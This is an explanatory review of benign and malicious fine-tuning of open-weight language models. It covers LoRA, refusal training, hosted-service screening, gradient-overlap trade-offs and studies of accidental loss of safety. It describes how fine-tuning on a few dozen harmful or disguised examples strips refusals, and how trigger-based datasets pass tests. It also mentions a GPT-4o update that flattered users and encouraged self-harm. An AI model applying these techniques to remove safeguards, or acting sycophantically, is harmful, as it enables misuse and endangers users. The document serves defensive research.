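# Benign and malicious fine-tuning of open language models, and the trade-off between usefulness and resistance to misuse

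## How open models are fine-tuned, and by whom

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. In the Harvard lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) traces the main ones from Meta's LLaMA in February 2023 to GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Zhipu published in August 2026. Most come without the data and code that produced them, and Lambert uses the term "open source" only for the few that include both.

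Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. A chemistry laboratory may fine-tune a model to get a better assistant, while someone else may do it to remove the model's safeguards. Safeguards are anything the developer built in before release to limit misuse, such as trained refusals of harmful requests. Both users work with the same software and often the same method, so a developer who tries to block the removal of safeguards risks blocking the laboratory too.

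### Parameters, loss and gradient descent

A language model is in effect a very large formula that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The adjustable numbers in the formula are called parameters, or weights. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, looked mostly at models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single graphics processor or a small cluster. The largest models now have more than a trillion.

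Training adjusts these numbers to lower a quantity called the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the text it should produce. For a prompt x and a desired answer y made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the usual loss is

L(θ) = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; θ),

where θ stands for all the parameters together. If the model gives the right next token a probability of one half, that token adds about 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of one in a hundred it adds about 4.6.

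The gradient of the loss, ∇L, records for each parameter how much the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ).

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. A training run repeats this step over many batches of examples. Pretraining, the first and by far the most expensive phase, uses trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning can work with very little data. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for customers who train models on the company's servers, recommends starting with 50 well-made examples.

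### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning updates every parameter. The main obstacle is memory, because the computer has to store each parameter along with its gradient and some running statistics. According to *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), an article by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the same model.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of that cost. It leaves each original weight matrix W fixed and adds a correction to it:

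W′ = W + γBA.

Here γ is a constant, and B and A are thin matrices, the only parts that training changes. If W has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is much smaller than d or k. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. With r = 16, B and A together hold 131,072, less than one per cent of that. B usually starts at zero, so the model begins training exactly as its developer left it. Hu and colleagues (2021) introduced the method in *LoRA* and used it to cut the number of trainable parameters in GPT-3 by a factor of 10,000 and the memory needed for training by a factor of three. The trained B and A form a small add-on that users can store and share separately from the model.

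*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics. At the usual low ranks, LoRA learned substantially less but did less damage to the model's abilities outside the task. Thinking Machines Lab later found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, provided the trainer gets a few details right, but falls behind when the dataset exceeds the capacity of the added matrices. The two findings are reasonably consistent if dataset size explains the difference. LoRA is good enough for most people who fine-tune, whether their purpose is benign or malicious.

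### How refusals get into a model

Pretraining text includes harmful material, and a newly pretrained model has not been trained to refuse requests. Developers train it to refuse afterwards, in a stage called safety alignment. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, a survey by Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), describes the two common methods. One is supervised fine-tuning on harmful questions paired with safe answers, which makes the safe answers more probable. The other is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and training moves the model towards the answers they prefer. In their own experiment, Huang and colleagues aligned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with only 1,000 examples.

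Refusal training is therefore itself a kind of fine-tuning. It works on the same parameters that a later user can train again.

### When a developer can act

The publisher of an open-weight model has to put all its safeguards in place before release. It can filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data, or change the alignment stage so that refusals are harder to remove. It can also ship a separate filter that screens questions and answers, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who holds the model can trivially switch such a filter off. Some licences forbid certain uses, but Lambert notes that courts have yet to test much of their wording.

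The publisher also cannot recall an open model once it has been released. In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month by the time they wrote. OpenAI could stop distributing that model, but existing copies would still work.

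In hosted fine-tuning, the customer uploads data, the provider trains the model on its own servers, and the customer uses the result without ever holding the parameters. The provider can therefore intervene at every stage. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes checks before and after training. The service first screens the data and stops the job if it finds too much harmful content. After training, it runs simulated conversations with the tuned model and blocks deployment if too many answers are harmful. OpenAI tests tuned models in 13 categories, each with its own pass mark. *Antibody* (2026) reviews several methods a provider can use during training, such as mixing safety examples into the customer's data. Once the model is in use, the provider can still monitor it and cut off the customer's account.

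Providers usually don't repeat the whole safety alignment after each customer's fine-tuning job, though that would seem the obvious remedy. According to Huang and colleagues, repeating it for every request costs too much and can spoil the customisation the customer paid for.

Checks by hosted fine-tuning services have also failed. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes experiments from 2023 in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples overrode many of the safeguards of two models. Doing this through OpenAI's service cost $0.20. Screening has since become stricter, but *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that datasets that look innocent can produce a model that behaves well in tests and becomes dangerous only when given a trigger that the attacker knows.

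A provider that hosts fine-tuning may miss an attack at one stage and catch it at another. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) conclude in *TAMPERBENCH*, a benchmark that runs attacks against open models and their defences, that defences acting during or after fine-tuning assume central control. With open weights, the only defences sure to be in place when someone starts training are those the developer built into the model before release.

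### Three cases

Engineers in additive manufacturing, the industrial form of 3D printing, adapt general language models to their field, as in *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026). Such benign fine-tuning leaves the safeguards intact if the model still refuses what it refused before. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned an aligned Llama 2 model only on a standard sentiment classification dataset, and its harmful score (the share of answers to harmful requests that a judge model marks as harmful) hardly changed. They had chosen a low learning rate partly to preserve the safeguards, so less careful fine-tuning may not have the same result.

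A retailer might train a customer-service assistant on its own chat logs without first removing abusive or otherwise harmful messages. The assistant could get better at handling returns but also start answering requests it used to refuse. This is benign fine-tuning that weakens safeguards by accident, and several studies in Huang and colleagues' survey found that it can happen even when the data contain nothing harmful. The retailer may well not notice if it checks only how the assistant performs on the intended task. When Huang and colleagues mixed more harmful examples into the training data, the harmful score rose while accuracy on the intended task stayed about the same.

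The last case is malicious fine-tuning, which many papers call harmful fine-tuning. For example, a fraudster might download a model and train it to write the phishing messages that the original refuses to write. The aim may be to remove the model's refusals or to teach it a harmful skill it never had. According to Casper and colleagues, thousands of open text models already exist in versions made to disable safeguards. WBUR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that the process used to take time and deep expertise but has become far more accessible.

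The retailer and the fraudster can end up with rather similar models, but different defences work for each. The retailer wants to keep the safeguards, so if the publisher offers safety examples to mix into the training data, the retailer has every reason to use them, even though nobody can enforce this. It will also train only a handful of times, with ordinary settings. The fraudster will ignore the safety examples and, if the first attempt fails, change the data or the settings and try again, perhaps after reading the paper that describes the defence. A finding that refusals survive ordinary fine-tuning is therefore good evidence that users like the retailer won't remove them by accident, but almost no evidence that they would withstand a determined attacker.

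Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that a practical defence can at best make this burdensome for attackers.

### The assumed attacker

Burdensome for whom? Research on open-weight models mostly assumes an attacker of the kind that Rosati and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, set out. The attacker has the weights and complete freedom to change them, along with the model's architecture, the loss and the way the model generates text. The attacker also has enough harmful examples, each a prompt with the answer it should get, and runs gradient descent on them for as many steps as the budget allows, keeping the version that does best. (A malicious customer of a hosted service has far less to work with. In the survey's standard set-up that customer chooses the data and nothing else.)

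This attacker is assumed to lack the means to train a comparable model from scratch. An organisation that could afford its own pretraining run would not need published weights, so safeguards in those weights could not stop it. Rosati and colleagues leave that problem to controls on computing power. Everyone else has to start from a published model, and the best open models trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to an estimate that Hossain and colleagues cite.

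The attack budget covers training steps, data, computing power and trial runs, the last of which are easy to overlook. Hossain and colleagues ran each attack 40 times against each model with different settings and kept the most harmful result, which is closer to what a patient attacker would do than a single run. They also required the model to keep most of its general ability, because a model that agrees to every request but can't help competently poses little threat.

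### What honest users gain

Organisations choose open weights for lower costs, data privacy and greater control, according to Maor's *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* (2026). For example, a company can fine-tune an open model on confidential records in-house, whereas a hosted service requires the company to upload them.

The best-documented uses of open models are in research. Miller and colleagues reviewed about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024 that named an open model in the title or abstract, and found 258 that needed access to the weights. Of these, 67% fine-tuned a model and 27% examined a model's internal workings. The sample leaves out everyone who doesn't publish, and it doesn't measure how common fine-tuning is among users in general. In one of the papers, researchers at Ohio State University fine-tuned several open models on chemistry data, and one of the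 resulting models beat GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, leading closed models of the time, on many chemistry tasks. Casper and colleagues also credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety studies of a near-frontier model possible.

Nobody can withdraw an open model once people have downloaded it, which helps honest users as well as malicious ones. By contrast, OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations on May 7, 2026, and its remaining customers will be unable to start new training jobs from January 6, 2027. Researchers who build on a closed model face a similar problem when the developer retires it, since nobody can then repeat their experiments.

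A defence that made a model impossible to fine-tune would stop fraudsters, and Rosati and colleagues accept that it would count as protection. They still want defended models to be trainable on harmless tasks, partly because such training is very useful and partly because they expect that people with no bad intentions would otherwise try to remove the defence.

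## Why the same training procedure can help or harm

A defence that stops attackers while letting honest users train has to tell the two apart somehow, and the training procedure gives it very little to go on. On a dataset D of N prompts xᵢ with desired answers yᵢ, fine-tuning minimises the average loss:

minimise over θ: (1/N) Σᵢ L(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ), for (xᵢ, yᵢ) in D.

Training with this formula can produce a chemistry tutor or a phishing assistant, depending on the dataset D. In *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, Rosati and colleagues write the attacker's objective in the same way, and only the label "harmful" on the dataset indicates harm. The label doesn't affect the calculation, which uses only tokens and their probabilities.

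Suppose a prompt asks for an email that tricks bank customers into giving up their passwords. Gradient descent makes the answer in the training data more probable, whether that answer is a refusal, as in safety alignment, or the email itself, as in a fraudster's dataset. If the bank's own security team wants realistic phishing emails for a staff exercise and trains on the same prompts and answers as the fraudster, with the same settings, it will produce the same model.

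### Removing refusals and adding knowledge

Malicious fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, so that it gives out information it already has, or it can add knowledge the model lacked. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's study of its gpt-oss models, treats the two as separate stages of training.

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) removed the safeguards from Llama 3 models of 1 to 405 billion parameters, in some runs by fine-tuning on just 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests. Without safeguards, compliance reached as much as 95%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy on the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Accuracy ranged from about 55%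 for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest.

Dombrowski and colleagues multiply accuracy by compliance to estimate how much dangerous help a model would give. For a model with 80% accuracy, increasing compliance from 5% to 95% raises this product from 0.04 to 0.76, even though the model has learned nothing about biology. The increase was greater for larger models because they had more knowledge to share. The measure is rough because WMDP questions are harmless in themselves, and a model that answers them well may do worse on a dangerous request. Fine-tuning also made answers to ordinary trivia questions worse by 10 to 30 percentage points, which the multiple-choice scores didn't show.

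Training on just 51 examples can have a broad effect because refusing is a general habit that covers thousands of subjects, so a few examples of compliance can change the model's answers to questions that never appeared in the data. Training on facts doesn't generalize in this way. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the identifier codes of medical and genetic terms, which are harmless facts that the model mostly didn't know. After training on 400 gene-related terms, the model learned only 5.8% of the codes for similar terms left out of the data. Arbitrary codes are an extreme case because knowing one doesn't help in guessing another. A skill such as writing exploits probably generalizes better.

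In the same experiment, fine-tuning brought out knowledge the model already had much more easily than it added new knowledge. Before training, the researchers sampled 50 answers from the model for each of 800 medical terms and counted a term's code as partly known if at least one answer was right. The model learned partly known codes after an average of 2.9 passes through the data, and the others after 11.4. By the twentieth pass, it had learned 98.4% of the first group and 69.7% of the second. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that fine-tuning may mainly teach a model to retrieve what it learned in pretraining. In the experiments of *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), fine-tuning added new facts slowly and quickly damaged old ones.

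*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can undo refusals or other safeguards that developers add after pretraining. When developers instead left dangerous material out of the pretraining data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, restoring the missing performance took up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The paper estimates that the computing would still cost less than $100 for an attacker who already has suitable data.

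The right defence depends on whether an attacker wants to remove refusals or add knowledge. An attacker who only wants to remove refusals can write the handful of examples needed in an afternoon, so any protection has to come from the model's weights. An attacker who wants to add knowledge has to find it first, so restricting access to the most dangerous datasets can help regardless of the weights. Developers also need to test a defence against both attacks, because a model may still refuse requests after learning something dangerous, or comply with every request but contain almost no dangerous knowledge.

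### Data with two uses

In biology and computer security, harmful datasets often look like useful ones, and sometimes they are the same data. A developer therefore cannot simply block training on the harmful kind.

Protein language models learn from amino acid sequences much as ordinary language models learn from text. A virologist can use one to predict how a mutation affects a viral protein, which is useful for developing vaccines and tracking new variants. The same prediction could help someone design a more dangerous virus. The developers of Evo 2, an open model trained on genomes, left viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants, out of its training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tests this safeguard by fine-tuning Evo 2 on such viruses, as a virologist who needed the model for legitimate work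 would also do.

Choosing more carefully which data to exclude helps only up to a point. Maiwald and colleagues define six nested sets of proteins that a developer might exclude. The widest covers all viral proteins and their close relatives, including proteins from viruses that infect only bacteria. The narrowest covers only influenza A, but vaccine researchers study that virus constantly. Excluding data also doesn't weaken predictions most for the most dangerous viruses. When the researchers excluded all viral proteins from their largest model's training data, its predictions of mutation effects clearly got worse only for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and barely changed for the influenza family.

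In capture the flag, a standard security training exercise, participants break into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Students and the people who defend company networks learn from these exercises, and OpenAI used them to train gpt-oss as an attacker might. Readers can likewise use a description of a software flaw to repair the flaw or to exploit it.

### What counts as malicious

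The bank's security team and the fraudster differ in intent, and most people would call only the fraudster's training malicious. Courts and licences can take intent into account, and a company that hosts fine-tuning can ask about it. A downloaded model's weights contain no information about who is training them, so a defence built into those weights cannot depend on intent.

Defining malicious training by its data is more practical for hosted services, which already screen datasets. But this definition treats a bank and a fraudster alike if they train on the same data, and it can miss attacks. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes training data with harmless answers and rewritten instructions that moved a model's weights closer to where openly harmful data moves them. A reviewer checking the answers one by one would have found nothing wrong.

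Rosati and colleagues instead judge training by the model's behaviour afterwards. The defender picks a measure of harmfulness and a threshold, and training counts as a successful attack once the model's score passes the threshold. This has the advantage of covering the retailer whose customer-service data weaken refusals by accident. But somebody has to decide what counts as harm, and Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that any such decision may give more weight to harm against some groups than others. A host can test the trained model against the threshold, whereas the publisher of open weights has to predict which kinds of training will lead to bad behaviour.

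The publisher collects examples of harmful training data, simulates attacks with them and adjusts the weights until those attacks fail. The resulting defence can react only to the changes that training makes to the parameters. It works to the extent that harmful training resembles the simulated attacks and useful training does not. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* that a real attacker need not copy the simulation and may even alter the weights before starting. A toxicologist whose data resemble the publisher's harmful examples could therefore have more trouble fine-tuning the model than a criminal whose data do not.

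### A numerical illustration

Simple geometry shows the trade-off between blocking harmful changes and allowing useful ones. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Let b be the gradient of the loss on a useful task and h the gradient on a harmful task, both of length 1. The cosine of the angle between them, c, measures how similar the parameter changes for the two tasks are. At c = 0 the changes are unrelated, and at c = 1 they are identical.

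With c = 0.6, we can set the harmful gradient to h = (1, 0) and the useful one to b = (0.6, 0.8). An ordinary training step moves the parameters against b. For very small steps, this improves performance on the useful task roughly in proportion to b·b = 1. It also improves performance on the harmful task in proportion to b·h = 0.6, even though the step is meant to improve only the useful task.

To prevent this, subtract from b the part that lies along h:

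b′ = b − (b·h)h = (0, 0.8).

A step against b′ leaves the harmful loss unchanged to first order. Progress on the useful task falls to b·b′ = 1 − c², which is 0.64 here, so the protection removes 36% of the progress per step. If the tasks are more alike, with c = 0.9, only 19% of the progress is left. At c = 1, where the bank and the fraudster have identical data, none is left.

A trainer can recover part of the loss by lengthening the shortened step to its original size. The progress is then √(1 − c²), which is 80% at c = 0.6 and about 44% at c = 0.9. *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) has the same expression for a related problem, the most safety a developer can add to a model without reducing its abilities. Young calls c² the tax rate, which is 0.36 and 0.81 at these two cosines.

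How much usefulness selective protection sacrifices therefore depends on how much the tasks overlap. The calculation also assumes that whoever runs the training agrees to subtract the harmful part. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) applies this kind of correction during training. When harmful examples made up a quarter of the data, the gradient of the user's task conflicted throughout the run with the gradient that preserves refusals. The method removed the conflicting part at each step, and the harmful score stayed low. A hosting company could run training this way, but an attacker who has downloaded the weights can skip the projection and train on h.

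### How large is the overlap?

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models on 20,000 mathematics problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful examples, then compared the main directions in which the weights moved. The useful and harmful updates shared far more of these directions than expected by chance. In the aligned models, the harmful update overlapped more with the useful update than with the update from the original alignment training.

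The researchers then tried to separate the two by training on mathematics with 20% harmful data mixed in and removing the part of the update that lay along the main directions of alignment training. Harmfulness fell, but so did accuracy in mathematics. Removing those directions reduced accuracy faster than removing random ones, with no extra gain in safety. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the directions matter for learning in general and have no special connection with safety. Their measure of overlap doesn't distinguish between updates that push the same way along a shared direction and updates that push opposite ways, so it can't be read as a value of c.

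*Safety Offset Learning* reports cosines of only 0.04 and 0.20 between an ordinary benign update and two harmful ones. By the formula above, these would reduce progress by 0.2% and 4%. But the cosines cover only 5% of the entries in one type of weight matrix, selected because ordinary benign training differed most from the disguised attack there, so they are little evidence about the model as a whole. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) measures the angle separately for each attention head, one of the many small components that relate tokens to each other, on the view that conflict is concentrated in some parts of a model.

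Training can restore harmful behaviour along more than one direction. *Safety Anchor* (2026) restricted harmful training to one randomly chosen direction at a time, and harmful behaviour returned in all eight trials, even though the eight changes to the weights were at right angles to one another. If a defence blocks several directions that overlap with the useful gradient, the losses in useful progress add up. In the invented example, if a defence had to remove eight such directions at right angles to one another, each with a cosine of only 0.3 to the useful gradient, the progress left would be 1 − 8 × 0.09, or 28%.

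The geometry also describes only the start of training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) selected benign examples whose gradients conflicted little with safety. In one comparison, this reduced the success rate of harmful requests after fine-tuning from 83.0% to 54.2%, which still left the model unsafe. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) attributes part of the damage to curvature, the way gradients change as the parameters change.

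In practice, the effects of SafeLoRA, which projects LoRA updates onto directions associated with alignment, vary between models. In the tests of *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), it made two Llama models safer but consistently less accurate. It made a Qwen model trained on science questions both less safe and less accurate.

Research on developers' own safety training is more encouraging. In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu et al. (2026) kept safety updates away from directions important for general ability, and report strong safety with no loss of accuracy in mathematics, coding or following instructions. This suggests that a model can be trained to refuse with little effect on its other abilities. Removing the refusals may then also leave those abilities largely intact, which may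 help explain why attackers can do it so easily. The Llama 3 models' steady WMDP scores are consistent with this explanation.

### Deriving the trade-off from overlap

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, derive a trade-off from the training data without any reference to angles. They consider a user who wants to keep the safeguards and therefore minimises the task loss plus λ times the loss on a set of safety examples. The number λ sets how much safety counts. They prove that the user's shortfall on the task, compared with the best possible result, is at most

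λ Σₓ D̂(x) · KL(μ̂(x) ‖ μ_f(x)),

where the sum runs only over prompts x that can occur in both datasets. D̂(x) is how often the prompt occurs in the safety data. The KL term, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, compares the answers that the safety data and the task data call for.

If the datasets share no prompts, or agree on the answers to those they share, the sum is zero and safety does not reduce usefulness. The loss comes from prompts that are answered in one dataset and refused in the other, such as a question about a toxic compound that appears in both a chemistry course and a list of requests to decline. A larger λ improves safety but also raises the limit on how much usefulness the user may lose.

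This is an upper limit on the usefulness lost to safety, so it proves that the loss is small when overlap is low, but not that it is large when overlap is high. It also assumes a model flexible enough to produce the right answers for every prompt in either dataset, which favours the optimistic case. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) gives a result in the other direction for much simpler, linear models. If the main directions of variation in the harmful and useful data line up perfectly, no choice of the model's internal features can make the harmful task slow to learn while keeping the useful one fast to learn.

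Chen and colleagues tested their theory on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Fine-tuning on code data, which had little in common with the safety data, caused the smallest loss, and fine-tuning on general instructions caused a larger one. But their "safety data" were themselves general instructions, with no particular connection to refusals. The experiment therefore supports the claim about overlapping datasets but does not show how large the loss is for real safety training. They also examined a second approach, which keeps the parameters close to those of the aligned model. It preserved the original behaviour well but limited learning more than the first approach did, and an attacker would use neither.

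According to Young's theory, some of the overlap comes from the data, and some arises because a model has to pack many features into limited space. Making models wider should reduce the second kind, unless the number of abilities grows just as fast. The theory assumes that safety and abilities correspond to straight directions inside the model, which may be only roughly true.

Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, found that the order of pretraining also matters, at least in tiny models. They trained two-layer networks to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, depending on the examples given, and later taught them to refuse one of the two tasks. Networks that had seen both tasks equally often from the start also began refusing the task they were meant to keep doing. Those that had first seen mostly one task learned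 to refuse much more selectively, because the two tasks relied on more separate parts of the network. Disabling part of the second layer cut accuracy to about half on both tasks in the evenly trained networks, but in the others it cut accuracy to 2% on one task and left it at 99% on the other. If large models behave similarly, developers could make selective safeguards easier to train by choosing the order of pretraining, though a more separate safeguard might also be easier for an attacker to find and remove.

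## How ordinary fine-tuning weakens safeguards by accident

Fine-tuning on harmless data can unintentionally remove many of a model's refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They trained the models for one pass through Alpaca and, separately, through Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They also connected Llama 2 to an image encoder and trained it on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of conversations about pictures. They used the officially recommended settings for Llama 2.

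Before and after training, the researchers sent each model 330 harmful requests from 11 categories that Meta's or OpenAI's usage policies prohibit, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5. The harmful score in the table is the share of answers rated 5.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
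| LLaVA-Instruct | not applicable | 0% → 18.8% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |

The starting scores differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message. Harmless data raised the score between a seventh and a third as much as the openly harmful examples did. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning got past the safeguards more often than others, so a user who spot-checks a few requests from another category may not notice the damage.

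Qi and colleagues suggested that the model might forget its safety training as it learns something new, or that training for helpfulness might work against refusing. They didn't test these ideas separately.

### Newer models

In models from 2024 and 2025, the effect of harmless fine-tuning on safeguards ranges from no damage to near-total collapse. In one of the worst cases, reported in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples raised the harmful score of Llama 3.1 8B from 6.2% to 75.4%, and that of Qwen2.5 7B from 7.3% to 63.6%. When the models first received extra refusal training on about 10,000 examples, both scores fell to zero, but fine-tuning on the same 100 harmless examples then raised them to 59.6% and 67.5%.

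Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, found that ordinary fine-tuning can instead strengthen refusals or leave them almost unchanged. They fine-tuned models with LoRA for one pass through 5,000 Alpaca examples, then sent 100 harmful requests. Llama 3.2 3B refused 95 of them, up from 82 before training. Qwen3 4B refused 99, down from 100.

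The same review warns that fine-tuning on purely harmless examples can break refusals, but its evidence comes from a deliberate attack. Training designed to overfit the model on ten harmless examples cut refusals from 74% to 6% in Llama and from 100% to 22% in Qwen. An ordinary user is unlikely to do this by chance, though many passes through a tiny dataset might have a similar effect.

All these newer models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the results are weak evidence about the largest open models.

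### Harmless examples that resemble harmful ones

A minority of harmless examples may cause most of the weakening, because they change the model much as harmful ones would. He, Xia and Henderson (2024) tested this in *What is in Your Safe Data?* by comparing gradients. When the gradients of a harmless and a harmful example point partly the same way, a training step on the harmless one also makes the harmful answer more likely. The researchers searched Alpaca for examples whose gradients were close to those of ten harmful examples and far from those of refusals to the same requests. Training Llama 2 on the top 100 gave a harmful score of 66.5%, compared with 13.0% for 100 random examples and 65.8% for 100 openly harmful ones. Selecting examples by the model's internal activations instead gave 71.0%.

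Many of the selected examples were lists or calculations. He and colleagues therefore took 100 random examples and rewrote the answers as lists, which raised the harmful score from 13.0% to 55.5%. Using 100 randomly chosen maths examples from Alpaca gave a score of 56.3%. Someone building a maths tutor or a recipe assistant might well have data like this.

Similar gradients don't fully account for these results. The gradients of lists had an average cosine similarity of only 0.05 with the harmful gradient, and those of problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths exercises, had 0.01. Yet random samples of the two did about equal damage, with scores of 39.4% and 41.0%. On GSM8K, the examples that selection by activations ranked as most similar to harmful data did less damage than those it ranked as least similar.

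In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuning on low-conflict examples weakened Llama 3.1's safeguards less than fine-tuning on random ones in five of six comparisons, but the harmful score still exceeded 52% every time. The paper concludes that random, high-conflict and low-conflict examples do comparable damage, though its main comparison gives figures only for random and low-conflict examples.

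One of its two selection methods may also be a poor test, because the paper describes it as ranking examples only by their similarity to harmful data. He and colleagues had already found that this doesn't work. Fine-tuning on the 100 lowest-ranked Alpaca examples gave a harmful score of 53.1%, higher than the 46.6% from the top 100. When they also accounted for distance from refusals, the lowest-ranked examples gave only 3.8%. Resemblance to harmful data probably affects how much training weakens safeguards, but randomly chosen data can be enough to make them collapse.

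### The first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) that refusals are fragile because they depend on how an answer begins. Llama 2 began its answers to 96.1% of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers made the version of Llama 2 without safety training start its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its harmfulness score fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, because text that opens with a refusal usually continues as one.

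The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of a compliant opening multiplied by the probability of a harmful continuation after that opening. Suppose safety training reduces the probability of a compliant opening from 0.5 to 0.001 but leaves the probability of a harmful continuation at 0.8. The probability of a harmful answer falls from 0.4 to 0.0008, and the model looks safe. If later training makes compliant openings common again, that probability rises back toward 0.4.

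Ordinary safety training does little to teach a model anything beyond opening with a refusal. People rarely write training examples in which an answer starts to comply and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful continuation for the training to correct.

This would explain why fine-tuning on lists weakens safeguards so much. Training on enough answers that start with "1." may teach the model to start that way whatever the request, instead of refusing with "I cannot".

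Qi and colleagues tested the idea by protecting the opening tokens during fine-tuning. Their method multiplies the usual gradient for each token by

w = 2 / (1 + (p/p₀)^β),

where p is the token's current probability and p₀ its probability in the original aligned model. At the start p equals p₀, so w is 1 and training proceeds normally. With β = 2, which they used for the second to fifth tokens, a tenfold rise in probability cuts the weight to about 0.02. With β = 0.1, which they used from the sixth token on, the weight is still 0.89.

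Ordinary fine-tuning on SAMSum, a set of dialogues with summaries, raised Llama 2's harmful score from 1.5% to 23.4%, but only to 3.2% when the first five tokens were protected. On a database-query task, the protection reduced the score after fine-tuning from 15.4% to 3.2%. Protecting these tokens prevented most of the accidental damage, which is good evidence that the damage was concentrated there, at least in Llama 2. Google's Gemma 7B, the other model in the experiment, lost hardly any safety on these tasks even without protection.

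Developers can also train a model to refuse partway through a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on examples that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, and found that it lost less safety when later fine-tuned on harmless data. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed harmful text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did, but this test didn't involve further fine-tuning.

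### Training settings

Poorly chosen training settings may cause much of the loss of safety. In their 2023 experiments, Qi and colleagues found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage. More passes through the data didn't always increase the damage, perhaps because an overfitted model also answers harmful requests badly. According to *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that aggressive settings destabilise safety.

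The results in *When Safety Routing Breaks* support this argument. The table shows the effect of five passes through Alpaca data on Llama 3.1 8B. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, with four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%.

| Training | Harmful score | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| Full fine-tuning, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% |
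| Full fine-tuning, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% |

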